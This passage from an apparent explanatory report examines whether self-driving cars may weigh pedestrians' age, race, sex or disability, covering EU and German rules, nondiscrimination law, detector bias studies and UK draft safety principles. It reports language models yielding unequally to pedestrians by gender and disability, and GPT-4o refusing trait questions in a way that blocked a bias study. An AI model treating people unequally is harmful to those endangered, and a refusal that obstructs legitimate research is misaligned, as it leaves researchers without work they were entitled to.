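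### How far the ban reaches

The ban seems more likely to cover only emergencies, because it appears in the part of Annex II on critical traffic scenarios, whose heading also includes "emergency operation". But if a tiny risk is enough to count as an "unavoidable alternative risk to human life", the ban also covers everyday choices such as lane position and following distance.

On the narrow reading, a manufacturer could give children a weight of 1.5 in ordinary driving if its planner switched to equal weights in an emergency. Its cars might then consistently leave older pedestrians less room than children. Since true dilemmas are rare, these small differences could affect more people than the cases the ban was written for.

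### What manufacturers have to document

The EU regulation requires manufacturers to give the approval authority documents showing that their system meets Annex II. Their safety analysis must cover how the system makes decisions, including in emergency manoeuvres. The authority then carries out spot checks and tests.

There is little guidance on applying the ban. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona et al., 2024), from the European Commission's research centre, gives voluntary guidance on the regulation but expressly offers none on the emergency requirements. A second addendum, published under the same title (Ciuffo, Reich et al., 2025), does not cover them either.

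The rest of the 2024 guidance is more useful. Ciuffo and colleagues say manufacturers should describe every input variable, its working range and its effect on the system's behaviour. Manufacturers should also describe the decision logic in normal and emergency operation, and show how they developed it. If a planner has an input for estimated age, the file should therefore reveal it.

A planner that learns directly from camera images may have no input variable for age. It can still react differently to children and older adults, because their ages affect what the camera sees. Even a complete list of its variables would then not show the authority whether age affects its decisions. Measuring the effect of age in simulation would be much more informative. The authority has to check some scenarios that are critical for decision-making. It could include the choice between the child and the older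 adult, but the guidance doesn't call for this.

General safety targets won't reveal the weight given to personal characteristics either, since it hardly affects a fleet's overall record. The regulation suggests a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. A manufacturer must also show that its system doesn't increase risk compared with human driving, overall and in each relevant scenario.

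The documents may matter more after a crash. The authority must keep the formal file for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends, and the manufacturer must keep its confidential safety analysis for ten years. If they show a child weight of 1.5, the older adult's family could argue that the car broke a mandatory safety rule. Under the new Product Liability Directive, such a breach can lead a court to presume that the car was defective, and the family might avoid the argument over lives and life-years.

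### The 2026 amendment

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) did not amend Annex II, so the ban is unchanged. The regulation mainly concerns automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space. Manufacturers could previously register at most 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type per year in the EU. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the amendment took effect on 24 March and removed this limit for valet parking. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) makes related changes for vehicles produced in unlimited numbers.

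The new Annex V protects vulnerable road users without assigning weights to people. The manufacturer must specify the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to. The car must base its safe distance from all road users and objects on this smallest object. If the manufacturer chooses a small child, an adult gets the same caution, so nobody is worse off because of their size. The tests place the object around the parked car, behind curves and on ramps.

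This works because the car can drive no faster than 30 km/h and has to avoid colliding with anything in its path. A car on a main road can't always stop in time, so it may still face a choice between two people. Even in a car park, the manufacturer chooses the smallest relevant object, and if that object is taller than a toddler, the tests may not show whether the car would stop for one.

### The dispute over numbers

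Some legal scholars criticise German law for leaving open whether a car that cannot save everyone may save the larger group, since the public strongly prefers saving more lives in surveys such as the Moral Machine. They argue that a rule against saving the larger group would let people die whom a car could have saved, and some of them believe that the state must decide the matter itself.

The critics also reject the comparison with the hijacked plane, because shooting it down means almost certain death for everyone on board, whereas a car's software compares chances of injury. They add that all road users share similar risks, and that before a crash nobody knows whether they will be in the larger or smaller group. Outside Germany, they rely on the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights, which in their view neither requires nor forbids counting lives.

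One case the critics cite concerns the 2002 siege of a Moscow theatre, in which Russian forces released a dangerous gas to overcome hostage-takers. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision to use the gas, partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving, but faulted the planning of the rescue. The precedent supports the critics only partly, because the gas was meant to save the same hostages it endangered, while a car that swerves into one person gives that person no benefit.

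Most German constitutional lawyers reply that human dignity forbids offsetting lives, so one person's claim not to be killed is no weaker when killing them would save more people. Survey results can't refute this argument, because constitutional rights exist partly to protect individuals from the majority. The argument is most persuasive when the single person is on the pavement and in no danger until the car turns. It is weaker when the brakes have failed and the car must hit one group or the other, because every option then kills someone.

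Even if the rules don't address the number of people at risk, the planner takes it into account by adding up the risks to everyone. Suppose a car can stay in its lane, with a 0.30 chance of killing each of three people, or swerve, with a 0.40 chance of killing one. The total is 0.90 for staying and 0.40 for swerving, so the car swerves. An engineer who objected to adding up lives could make the planner minimise the highest risk to any one person instead. The car would then compare 0.30 with 0.40 and stay in its lane. Neither planner uses personal characteristics, so the ban allows both.

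## What general nondiscrimination law covers

Most countries have no vehicle rule like the German and EU ban on weighing personal characteristics, so only ordinary nondiscrimination law could forbid a car from weighing age. Wilk (2019), in *Teaching AI, Ethics, Law and Policy*, describes a car that must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old grandmother, and asks what it should do if the law forbids age discrimination. In most places the law forbids such discrimination only within certain relationships, usually by protecting employees, tenants, borrowers and customers. A grandmother crossing the road has no such relationship with the company whose car hits her. Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning*, find the same problem for robots in general, because the statutes mainly cover employment and may leave gaps elsewhere.

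### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination (disparate treatment in the US) means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. The claimant must have a trait that the statute protects, must have been treated worse than someone without it would have been, and must show that the trait was the reason.

This comparison is easy to make in simulation. The car with a child weight of 1.5 swerves into an older adult to spare a child. If the older adult is replaced by a second child with the same 0.40 chance of death, the weighted risk is 0.60 (1.5 × 0.40) for swerving and 0.45 for staying, so the car stays in its lane. The car hits the older adult but spares a child in the same position, and only age differs between the two cases.

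British courts don't require a bad motive to find discrimination. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people swim free once they reached pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. A 61-year-old man had to pay, while his wife, also 61, did not. The House of Lords held that this was sex discrimination, even though the council meant well, because he would have got in free if he had been a woman.

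American courts look for intent. An engineer who writes down a weight of 1.5 intends to treat people differently by age, which is usually enough even if the aim is to protect children. A learned weight of 1.5 is harder to challenge because nobody chose it. Londoño and colleagues point out that US law defines discrimination through causation and intent, which are difficult to apply to a machine's decisions, and that the company using the machine often doesn't know about the effect. If engineers measure the weight and the company sells the car anyway, the claimant has better evidence. But the company can still argue that it only tolerated the weight, because American courts distinguish between wanting an effect on a group and accepting it.

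Indirect discrimination (disparate impact in the US) is a neutral rule that puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. A planner that left less room for anyone who crossed slowly would be an example, since older people tend to walk more slowly. Ogletree Deakins, an American law firm, sets out how such a claim works in employment:

1. The claimant identifies a particular practice that causes the disparity.
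2. The employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

European law similarly requires the defendant to show that the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The car's age weight isn't neutral, so it would normally be direct discrimination, which is harder to defend. Age is a partial exception. British law, for instance, lets a defendant justify direct age discrimination as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, but doesn't allow that defense for direct race or sex discrimination.

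### The same weight in a warehouse

Suppose a warehouse company runs driverless forklifts with the same planner, and one swerves away from an 18-year-old apprentice and into a 60-year-old worker because the planner prioritizes young people. In the US, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 and over in the conditions of their employment, which probably include how likely the company's machines are to hit them. In the EU, a 2000 directive covers age discrimination in working conditions.

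If a car with identical software hits the 60-year-old in the street on the way home and causes the same injury, neither law applies, because the company that made the car isn't the victim's employer.

### The American statutes

In the Civil Rights Act of 1964, Title VII covers employment, Title II covers places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres, and Title VI covers programmes that receive federal money. None of these titles prohibits age discrimination.

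Section 1981, which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866, comes closer to protecting a pedestrian. It guarantees an equal right to make contracts, and it also gives everyone the same benefit as white citizens of laws "for the security of persons and property". A car that gave less weight to Black pedestrians' safety would seem to deny them that benefit. But federal appeals courts disagree about whether this second guarantee binds private companies or only people acting with state authority. The pedestrian would also have to prove that the discrimination was intentional and that race made the difference. Section 1981 doesn't cover age discrimination, so it couldn't help the older adult.

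The Americans with Disabilities Act applies to private companies whose main business is transporting people, which should include robotaxi operators, and it protects their passengers. A wheelchair user crossing the road would have a better chance with a claim against a city than against a robotaxi operator, because the act also covers public services, and one federal appeals court has held that these include sidewalks. The act might apply if the city ran driverless buses that gave wheelchair users less weight than other pedestrians.

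City buses are also the strongest case for applying the Age Discrimination Act of 1975, which covers programmes that receive federal money. It protects people of every age, and its text refers to any "person", so a pedestrian hit by a driverless bus could at least argue that it applies. But the Act allows a programme to consider age where necessary for its normal operation or for an objective set by law. It also generally allows private lawsuits only to stop a practice, not to collect damages, so the older adult's family would get no money. The Act does not cover a carmaker that sells to private buyers and receives no federal funding.

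California's Unruh Civil Rights Act is broader because it covers businesses of every kind. Age isn't on its list of protected traits, but courts treat the list as a set of examples. In *Candelore v. Tinder* (2018), a California appeals court let a claim proceed against a dating app that charged people over 30 more for its premium service. Tinder argued that younger people have less money, but the court held that a generalisation about an age group couldn't justify charging individuals more.

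A robotaxi passenger could use the same reasoning. Suppose the operator has programmed the taxi to give passengers under 30 double weight, and the taxi faces the earlier choice between hitting a pedestrian in its lane (a 0.30 chance of killing the pedestrian) and hitting a barrier (a 0.20 chance of killing its passenger).

| Passenger | Cost of staying | Cost of hitting the barrier | What the taxi does |
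|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years old | 0.30 | 0.40 | stays |
| 70 years old | 0.30 | 0.20 | hits the barrier |

The 70-year-old paid the same fare for less protection, so they would have a good claim under the Unruh Act, which provides at least $4,000 for each violation. The pedestrian bought nothing from the operator, so they probably have no claim under the Act. California's product liability law, by contrast, protects bystanders at least as well as customers.

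### Europe and the UK

Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on any ground, including age. The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. The EU's Court of Justice has let individuals rely on Article 21 against private employers, but in a field that EU legislation already covered. For goods and services, EU directives prohibit discrimination based on race and sex, but not age.

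An EU directive proposed in 2008 would extend protection against discrimination based on religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation to healthcare, education, housing and other goods and services. A European Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that it would fill a "major gap". Every member state must agree to it, and Italy, Germany and the Czech Republic were still blocking it in June 2025 (Agence Europe, *Italy, Germany and Czech Republic still reject adoption of ‘anti-discrimination’ directive*).

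In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed equal treatment directive, but it later decided to keep it. By that November, a very large majority of delegations supported the text, though three still had general reservations, according to the Council of the European Union's progress report, *Proposal for a Council Directive on implementing the principle of equal treatment* (2025). The Commission made the proposal a priority for 2026, and reaching an agreement is one aim of the Irish presidency in the second half of that year, according to EPR's *Irish Presidency to Promote Employment of Persons with Disabilities*.

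The directive would do little for the older adult if adopted. It would protect people seeking goods and services, which a pedestrian isn't doing, and the latest text has a provision allowing some differences of treatment by age. One delegation wants that provision to cover the other traits too.

Germany already goes further than EU law requires. Its General Equal Treatment Act covers age in everyday contracts that a business offers to the public on similar terms, regardless of who the customer is. Omnilex (2019) reproduces a judgment from a dispute over places on a law-study programme. The appeal court had held that the act didn't apply because the applicants' personalities mattered so much. A robotaxi takes almost anyone who pays, so its passengers should be covered. The operator could still defend an age weight by showing an objective reason for it, such as preventing danger.

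A pedestrian has no contract with the operator. A crash creates a legal obligation to pay damages, but only after the car's software has determined whom to hit. Germany's federal anti-discrimination agency (Antidiskriminierungsstelle des Bundes) concedes in its *Handbuch „Rechtlicher Diskriminierungsschutz“* that the act is far from covering every area of life.

In Britain, section 29 of the Equality Act 2010 bars businesses that serve the public from discriminating against someone by refusing a service, offering it on worse terms, or subjecting the person to "any other detriment" while providing it. The first two clearly concern customers, and the third is more naturally read as limited to them too. A pedestrian who was run over could argue that this is a detriment and that the third ban protects anyone the service harms, but would probably lose.

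The British act also protects only one of the two people in the running example, because its rules on age in services don't apply to anyone under 18. Even if section 29 extended to pedestrians, the older adult's family could use it against a car that favoured children, but the child's family couldn't use it against a car that favoured older people.

### When the government sets the weight

The US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection restricts governments. It would apply if a state ordered manufacturers to count a child at 1.5 in every car on its roads, but it doesn't restrict a manufacturer that chooses that weight itself.

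Approval falls in between. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co.* (1974), a state regulator had approved an electricity company's general terms, which let the company cut off customers who didn't pay. The Supreme Court held that the company was acting privately, because the regulator hadn't ordered the practice. Similar reasoning would apply to a vehicle regulator that approves a car without examining its weights, but not to one that requires the 1.5 as a condition of approval, because that regulator would have made the choice itself.

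A court reviews such an order more or less strictly depending on the trait. For race it applies strict scrutiny, so the government needs a compelling purpose and must use race no more than that purpose requires. A weight that favoured one race by even 1% would almost certainly fail.

Courts apply an intermediate test to laws that treat people differently by sex. *Craig v. Boren* (1976) concerned an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state defended it as a traffic safety measure, citing figures that 2% of men and 0.18% of women aged 18 to 20 had been arrested for drunk driving. The Supreme Court found the link between sex and drunk driving too weak to justify treating all young men differently. A state that ordered cars to favour women because of survey answers would have a weaker case than Oklahoma, because it would lack a safety argument. The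 court also held, in a 1984 custody case about race, that the law can't give effect to private prejudice.

Courts review age classifications under the most lenient test, rational-basis review. Robert Murgia was a Massachusetts state police officer in excellent health who had to retire at 50. In *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the rule because fitness tends to decline with age. A rational link to a legitimate purpose was enough, even if the rule suited some officers poorly, as it plainly did Murgia. The Court justified the lenient test by reasoning that older people hadn't faced the same history of discrimination as racial minorities, and that everyone who lives long enough reaches old age.

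A state that ordered the 1.5 weight could justify it as a way to save years of life. A child has far more years to lose, so the weight is rationally related to that purpose, and courts would probably uphold the order. They would uphold an order to ignore age just as readily, since treating every death as equal is also a legitimate purpose.

The older adult's family would have one promising reply, that the state had unequally burdened the right to life. Courts apply strict scrutiny to an unequal burden on a fundamental right, whatever trait the law uses to divide people. Murgia lost partly because nobody has a fundamental right to a government job. The state would answer that the car was going to endanger somebody anyway, and that the state had only decided how to distribute the danger. That answer is weaker if the older adult was in no danger until the car turned.

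European governments have less freedom. An authority that approves a car under EU rules is implementing EU law, so Article 21 applies and any age distinction would have to be proportionate. In Britain, section 29 covers public functions as well as services, so an adult could challenge an approval authority's decision to require the weight. The section doesn't cover Parliament or ministers when they make legislation. British public bodies must also consider equality before they act. The Court of Appeal held in 2020 that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not properly checking whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. A British authority that approved a planner without considering age might face the same criticism.

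### The US retreat on indirect discrimination

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate liability for indirect discrimination "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which criticises the order in *Trump’s Executive Order*, says it told agencies to give such cases low priority and ask courts to lift earlier settlements based on them.

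The Department of Justice (2025) removed the provisions on indirect discrimination from its Title VI rules in December 2025. The departments of the Interior, Transportation, Agriculture and Labor followed between May and July 2026. The Education Department also did so, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), as did the health department, whose rule of 24 July took effect immediately (LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*).

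The transport rule matters most for cars and buses. The Department of Transportation (2026) deleted a ban on methods that have "the effect" of discriminating by race, colour or national origin, effective 11 June. For example, a federally funded city might run driverless buses that leave pedestrians less room on narrow streets where most residents are Black. Before June, the department could have acted because of the effect alone, but it now needs evidence that the city intended to discriminate. The pedestrians couldn't have enforced the old rule themselves, because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals can't sue over indirect discrimination under Title VI.

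The department's case rests partly on *Sandoval*, where the court said that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination. The department also argues that liability for effects pushes organisations to consider race to avoid lawsuits. The bus example suggests that whether this happens depends largely on the remedy. The city would need racial data to discover the problem, but it could then have the bus leave everyone more room, without considering anyone's race as it drives.

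Employment law has changed less, because Congress wrote indirect discrimination into Title VII and an agency can't repeal a statute. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that liability based on effects alone is unconstitutional (HR Law Watch, *Disparate impact theory faces further federal scrutiny*, 2026). Ogletree Deakins stresses that this is the executive branch's view and doesn't bind the courts, so employees can still sue. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a plan to withdraw its guidelines on indirect discrimination for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In housing, HUD (2026) has proposed removing its rule on indirect discrimination and leaving the question to the courts.

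Some states are resisting the federal changes. On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that civil rights protections remain enforceable and that they will keep enforcing them (NFHA (2026)). The federal changes also do not affect state laws on indirect discrimination.

Under the new federal rules, data on unequal outcomes can still help prove intentional discrimination. If the city's own simulations showed that its buses endangered Black pedestrians more than other pedestrians and the city did nothing, a lawyer could present the results as evidence of intent.

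The order did not change whether the age weight of 1.5 is lawful in the US. The weight is direct discrimination, which the order doesn't affect, and Title VI never covered age.

### Which weights would be unlawful

The answers below cover only general nondiscrimination law. In Germany and the rest of the EU, the vehicle rules may forbid a weight that nondiscrimination law allows. The answers in the last column apply if a public authority has ordered the weight.

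| Trait | Jurisdiction | Unlawful against a pedestrian? | Unlawful against a robotaxi passenger? | Unlawful if ordered by the state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | US, federal law | No, except perhaps in a federally funded programme | No, with the same exception | Probably not |
| Age | California | Probably not | Probably | Probably not |
| Age | EU law | No | No | Yes, unless proportionate |
| Age | Germany | No | Yes, without an objective reason | Probably, under the constitution |
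| Age | UK | Probably not | Yes for adults, unless proportionate | Yes for adults, unless proportionate or set by legislation |
| Race | US, federal law | Courts disagree | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Race | EU law, Germany, UK | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | US, federal law | No | Probably not | Probably |
| Sex | California | Probably not | Yes | Probably |
| Disability | US, federal law | Probably not, unless a public body runs the vehicle | Yes | Probably, under the disabilities act |

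## Unequal risk without any trait in the code

A manufacturer can obey the EU ban on weighting, give everyone a weight of 1, and still sell a car that puts one group at more risk than another, because the probability of a collision and the severity of the harm can differ between groups. The planner also leaves out anyone the car has failed to detect, which has the same effect as giving that person a weight of 0.

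### The motorcyclist with the helmet

Goodall describes a car that has to hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Suppose the collision would kill the rider with the helmet 30% of the time and the other rider 50% of the time. A car that gives both lives equal weight and minimizes expected deaths would always hit the rider with the helmet.

In a thousand such encounters, a car that minimises severity would kill 300 riders with helmets and none without. A car that chose at random would kill about 150 with helmets and 250 without, or 400 in all. Minimising severity therefore saves a hundred lives but doubles the deaths among riders who took the precaution of wearing a helmet.

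It also changes how a helmet affects a rider's risk. The table shows one rider's chance of dying in such an encounter, assuming the car chooses at random if both riders are equally protected.

| | Other rider has a helmet | Other rider has no helmet |
|---|---|---|
| This rider has a helmet | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| This rider has no helmet | 0 | 0.25 |

Each rider is safer without a helmet, whatever the other does. If both act on that, the chance that somebody dies rises from 0.30 to 0.50. Hardly anyone would leave a helmet at home for this reason, because these encounters are very rare and the helmet helps in every other crash. But a rider who wears one can still fairly complain of being put at greater risk for it. People in a heavy car might have a similar complaint, because the harm formula that Geisslinger and colleagues used takes account of each party's mass, and a planner may steer towards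 whoever is likely to be hurt less.

Helmet use can correlate with a protected trait even though it isn't one itself. British law exempts turban-wearing Sikhs from the rule that motorcyclists must wear helmets. Even with no input for religion, a planner that minimised severity would tend to spare a rider in a turban, while one that gave less weight to people who neglect their own safety would tend to hit him.

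### Walking speed and neighbourhood

A proxy is a neutral input that carries information about a protected trait. Walking speed is a proxy for age and disability, and a planner can do harm by using it or by ignoring it. Suppose a simple planner uses a crossing speed of 1.3 metres per second for everyone. It predicts that a pedestrian will clear a 3.5-metre lane in 2.7 seconds, and plans to drive through one second after that. An older pedestrian who walks at 0.9 metres per second needs 3.9 seconds and is still in the lane when the car arrives. A better planner would keep measuring the pedestrian's speed and slow the car. Removing walking speed from the inputs because it is a proxy for age would make the car more dangerous to older people.

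Neighbourhood is harder to defend as an input. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites American research in which drivers yielded less often to Black pedestrians, who waited 32% longer to cross as a result. A planner trained on recordings of such drivers could learn to do the same. If its inputs included the street but not skin colour, it might learn to yield less often in the neighbourhoods where most Black pedestrians live.

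People may be unable to spot a proxy in the data. Londoño and colleagues warn that a robot trained on recorded walking paths can learn to distinguish men from women, even if a person looking at the same paths could not.

### Pedestrians the car does not detect

A pedestrian detector is software that draws a box around each person in a camera image. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) tested eight detectors on BDD100K, a public collection of American street images. It compared results for 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned pedestrians, using a score that rises when a detector finds people and falls when it raises false alarms. When a box had to overlap the correct one by at least 75%, the average score was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. When a 50% overlap was enough, the scores were 92.0% and 91.4%.

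The detectors therefore seem to have found both groups about equally well but placed the boxes less accurately around darker-skinned people. That could still matter if the car misjudged where someone was standing. Removing partly hidden pedestrians from the test did not close the gap. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that, with only 100 darker-skinned pedestrians, their estimate for that group could be off by 17 percentage points, more than the gap itself. They are somewhat reassured by finding the same pattern across models and in a larger set of images.

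A later study, *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found the largest differences by age. It tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 images from four sets of street scenes. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. Much of this difference is probably because children look smaller in an image. At night, the figures rose to 63.2% and 37.7%, although the main night-time set contained only 68 children. The detectors missed men and women about equally by day, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men.

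The result for skin tone changed between versions of the study. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Driverless car, less attentive to minority groups* reports an early finding that detection was 7.52% more accurate for light-skinned pedestrians. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* adds that the bias grew in poor light. In the later version, the average gap is 0.44 percentage points, and the detectors missed light-skinned pedestrians slightly more often. This fits the 2019 results better than it first appears, because Li and colleagues used the 3,513 pedestrians whose skin tone Wilson's team had labelled in BDD100K's training images and accepted a 50% overlap, the standard at which Wilson's team had also found almost no gap. Those labels cover only people who appear large in the image, so neither study provides much evidence on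 how skin tone affects detection at a distance.

More recently, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) examined posture, testing eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors were more likely to miss people seen from the side, the usual view of someone crossing in front of a car. They also did worse with people whose legs were together or whose lower body was hidden. The study did not repeat the comparisons by age or skin tone, but posture could itself be a proxy, for instance for wheelchair use.

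Engineers influence these figures by choosing how confident a detector must be before a detection counts. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues raised that threshold from 0 to 0.75, one detector's miss rate rose from 7% to 61%, while the best detector's rose from 1% to 11%. A lower threshold misses fewer people but makes the car brake more often for things that aren't there.

A detection gap can put children at more risk than adults even when the car gives everyone equal weight. If we reverse the probabilities in the running example, staying in the lane has a 0.40 chance of killing the child, and swerving has a 0.30 chance of killing the older adult. The car should swerve, but it will stay in the lane if it hasn't detected the child. With the average miss rates from Li and colleagues, and assuming that the car always detects the older adult, it would kill about 176 undetected children in a thousand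 encounters. If the person in the lane were an adult, the figure would be 95.

Those totals are far too high for a real robotaxi because they are based on a single camera image, while a car takes many images a second and may also have laser sensors and radar. But the gap may not disappear with more images, since a child who is small in one image is still small in the next. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for a robotaxi in service.

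Closing a detection gap need not make anyone else less safe, which makes it different from changing a weight. Wilson and colleagues retrained a detector to penalize errors on darker-skinned people three times as heavily. On a strict measure of detection, its score rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people.

### Changing only the trait

A tester can look for unequal treatment by running a simulated scene twice, changing only the pedestrian's trait and keeping the position, speed, clothing, light and traffic the same. If the car brakes later or passes closer in one version, the trait must have caused the difference, provided the simulator adds no randomness. The tester then repeats this in thousands of scenes to see whether the difference is consistent.

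Yoldas and colleagues did something similar with language models, which some researchers now use to make driving decisions. They collected 3,157 written descriptions of real scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, added a phrase such as "wheelchair user" to each, and asked the models whether the car should stop. Llama-3.1, a small model from Meta, stopped at least 99.6% of the time for every type of disability tested except paralysis, where the rate was 95%. Qwen-3, a small model from Alibaba, stopped for 61% of women, 92% of pedestrians whose gender was not given, and only 10% of paralysed people. GPT-4o nearly always stopped, and its rates differed by about half a percentage point by religion.

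The result for paralysis is hard to interpret because a model may have reacted to the contradiction in a paralysed pedestrian setting off across the road. Some of Qwen-3's other differences may also come from the extra words. The models are small or old by current standards, and none is known to drive a robotaxi. Still, the test found differences even though there were no written weights to inspect.

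Photographs are harder to test with because a tester can't easily change the person and keep everything else the same. Yoldas and colleagues instead selected images in which a model had judged that the pedestrian wanted to cross and that the car needed to stop. They then asked the model separately whether the car should stop and what traits the pedestrian had. The typical stopping rate ranged from 1% to 30% depending on the model, so the models often contradicted their earlier judgements. The rates also varied with the traits the models attributed to the pedestrians, which may have been wrong. A simulator removes the need to infer pedestrians' traits or find matching photographs.

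The tester has to decide what counts as part of the trait. If an older pedestrian in the simulation walks as fast as a younger one, the test will show whether the car reacts to an older appearance, but it will miss any harm that comes from walking slowly. So the tester should run the scene again with realistic walking speeds. The first run tests for direct discrimination and the second for indirect discrimination. For children, the tester has to change height too, since a simulated child as tall as an adult would hide the detection problem.

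The tester also has to make the change in the simulated camera image, so that it can affect the detector, the prediction software and the planner. Replacing "child" with "adult" in the planner's input proves little if the planner never receives that label in normal operation.

### Why deleting the trait can hide the problem

Londoño and colleagues point out that most robots never receive traits such as age as explicit inputs. Removing age from the inputs to a car's planner, the obvious way to comply with a ban on weighing it, may therefore change the car's behaviour very little.

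The deletion makes that behaviour harder to check. The original images had no skin tone labels, so Wilson and colleagues had to hire people to add them before they could measure any gap. GPT-4o refused to answer questions about the gender or ethnicity of people in photographs, so Yoldas and colleagues had to leave the model out of their image tests. The refusal may protect privacy, but it also prevented them from finding out whether the model treated people differently on either basis.

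A manufacturer can label age, sex and disability in its test scenes without giving those labels to the planner used on the road.

### Rules on inputs and rules on outcomes

The EU ban on weighting mainly restricts the inputs the planner may use when it compares people. A manufacturer can comply before anyone is hurt, and an inspector may be able to check for a written weight by reading a file. But the planner that hits the rider wearing a helmet would probably pass, and so would a car that fails to detect twice as many children as adults.

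A rule on outcomes looks at who gets hurt, or who would get hurt in simulation, whatever the cause. It covers detectors and proxies as well as weights. Its weakness is that somebody must choose a measure, and a bad choice can reward a worse system. Two of the detectors that Li and colleagues tested illustrate this:

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 points |
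| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 points |

A rule that limited only the gap would favour CSP, even though CSP misses nearly twice as many children. A regulator would do better to check the children's miss rate first.

An outcome rule could also tempt a manufacturer to break the rule on inputs. To offset children's higher average miss rate, it might give each detected child a weight of 1.36, the adults' detection rate of 76.2% divided by the children's 56.1%. In the original running example, that would be just enough to make the car swerve into the older adult. The weighting would breach the EU ban and would not protect the children the car hadn't detected.

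In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission leaned towards judging cars by their outcomes. Romanova (2024), in *Elements of Legislation for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, quotes the group's view that it may be impossible to regulate a car's exact behaviour in a critical situation. The group would accept that behaviour as ethical if it "emerges organically from a continuous statistical distribution of risk" that aims at safer roads and equality between categories of road users. It also wanted cars to adapt to vulnerable people rather than the reverse. This approach emphasises everyday risks over rare dilemmas.

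Equalising risk can increase the total number of deaths, though. In the helmet example, a car could give both riders the same risk of death by hitting the one with the helmet 62.5% of the time. In a thousand encounters, about 188 riders of each kind would die, 375 in all, compared with 300 if the car minimised severity. The group's formula includes both safety and equality but doesn't specify how many extra deaths to accept for the sake of equality.

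The legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu has argued that self-driving cars can introduce structural discrimination. Human drivers react to emergencies in different ways, so the harm falls on different people, but when a whole fleet follows the same rule, the harm can fall on the same kind of person each time. A court that considers one crash would miss this pattern, which is a good reason to have a regulator look for it using data on the whole fleet.

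### The UK's draft principles

Britain is considering a rule on outcomes. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport minister to publish a statement of safety principles and to have particular regard to it when deciding whether a self-driving vehicle may use the roads. In June 2026 the Department for Transport proposed ten principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026).

Principle 6 is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for all, including by "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Principle 7 is that they should interact safely with everyone, particularly those most at risk in a collision, such as children, older adults and disabled people. Unlike most nondiscrimination law, both principles apply whether or not the person in danger is a customer.

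The invented figures below show pedestrian deaths over the same distance driven.

| | Children | Adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| System A | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| System B | 24 | 26 | 50 |

System B causes the fewest deaths but kills more children than human drivers do. Principle 6 counts against it, unless its manufacturer can argue that four more deaths among children are proportionate to 74 fewer among adults. The department's commentary suggests this argument should fail, since it says an overall improvement shouldn't come at the expense of any group's safety. System A looks acceptable because nobody is worse off, even though adults gain far more than children.

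The draft doesn't define "group". The department's discussion mentions cyclists and pedestrians, and the safety figures it cites from Waymo use similar categories: 92% fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries than human drivers, and 82% fewer each for cyclists and motorcyclists. Figures like these can't reveal a System B because they combine children and adults.

The principles also don't resolve the helmet example. Under principle 6, a vehicle should minimise the potential for harm, which favours hitting the rider with the helmet, and principle 7 favours protecting the rider without one. But always hitting the rider with the helmet may disproportionately increase the risk to people who wear them. The minister only has to have regard to the principles, so there is room to weigh one against another.

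Proving a breach from crash records would take a long time. The department declined to set a numerical safety target partly because early fleets will be too small to produce reliable statistics. Even in the table, the difference between 20 and 24 children's deaths could easily be due to chance, since a count of that size typically varies by four or five. Before a vehicle goes on sale, the best evidence would come from simulations that change one trait at a time, but the draft doesn't require them.

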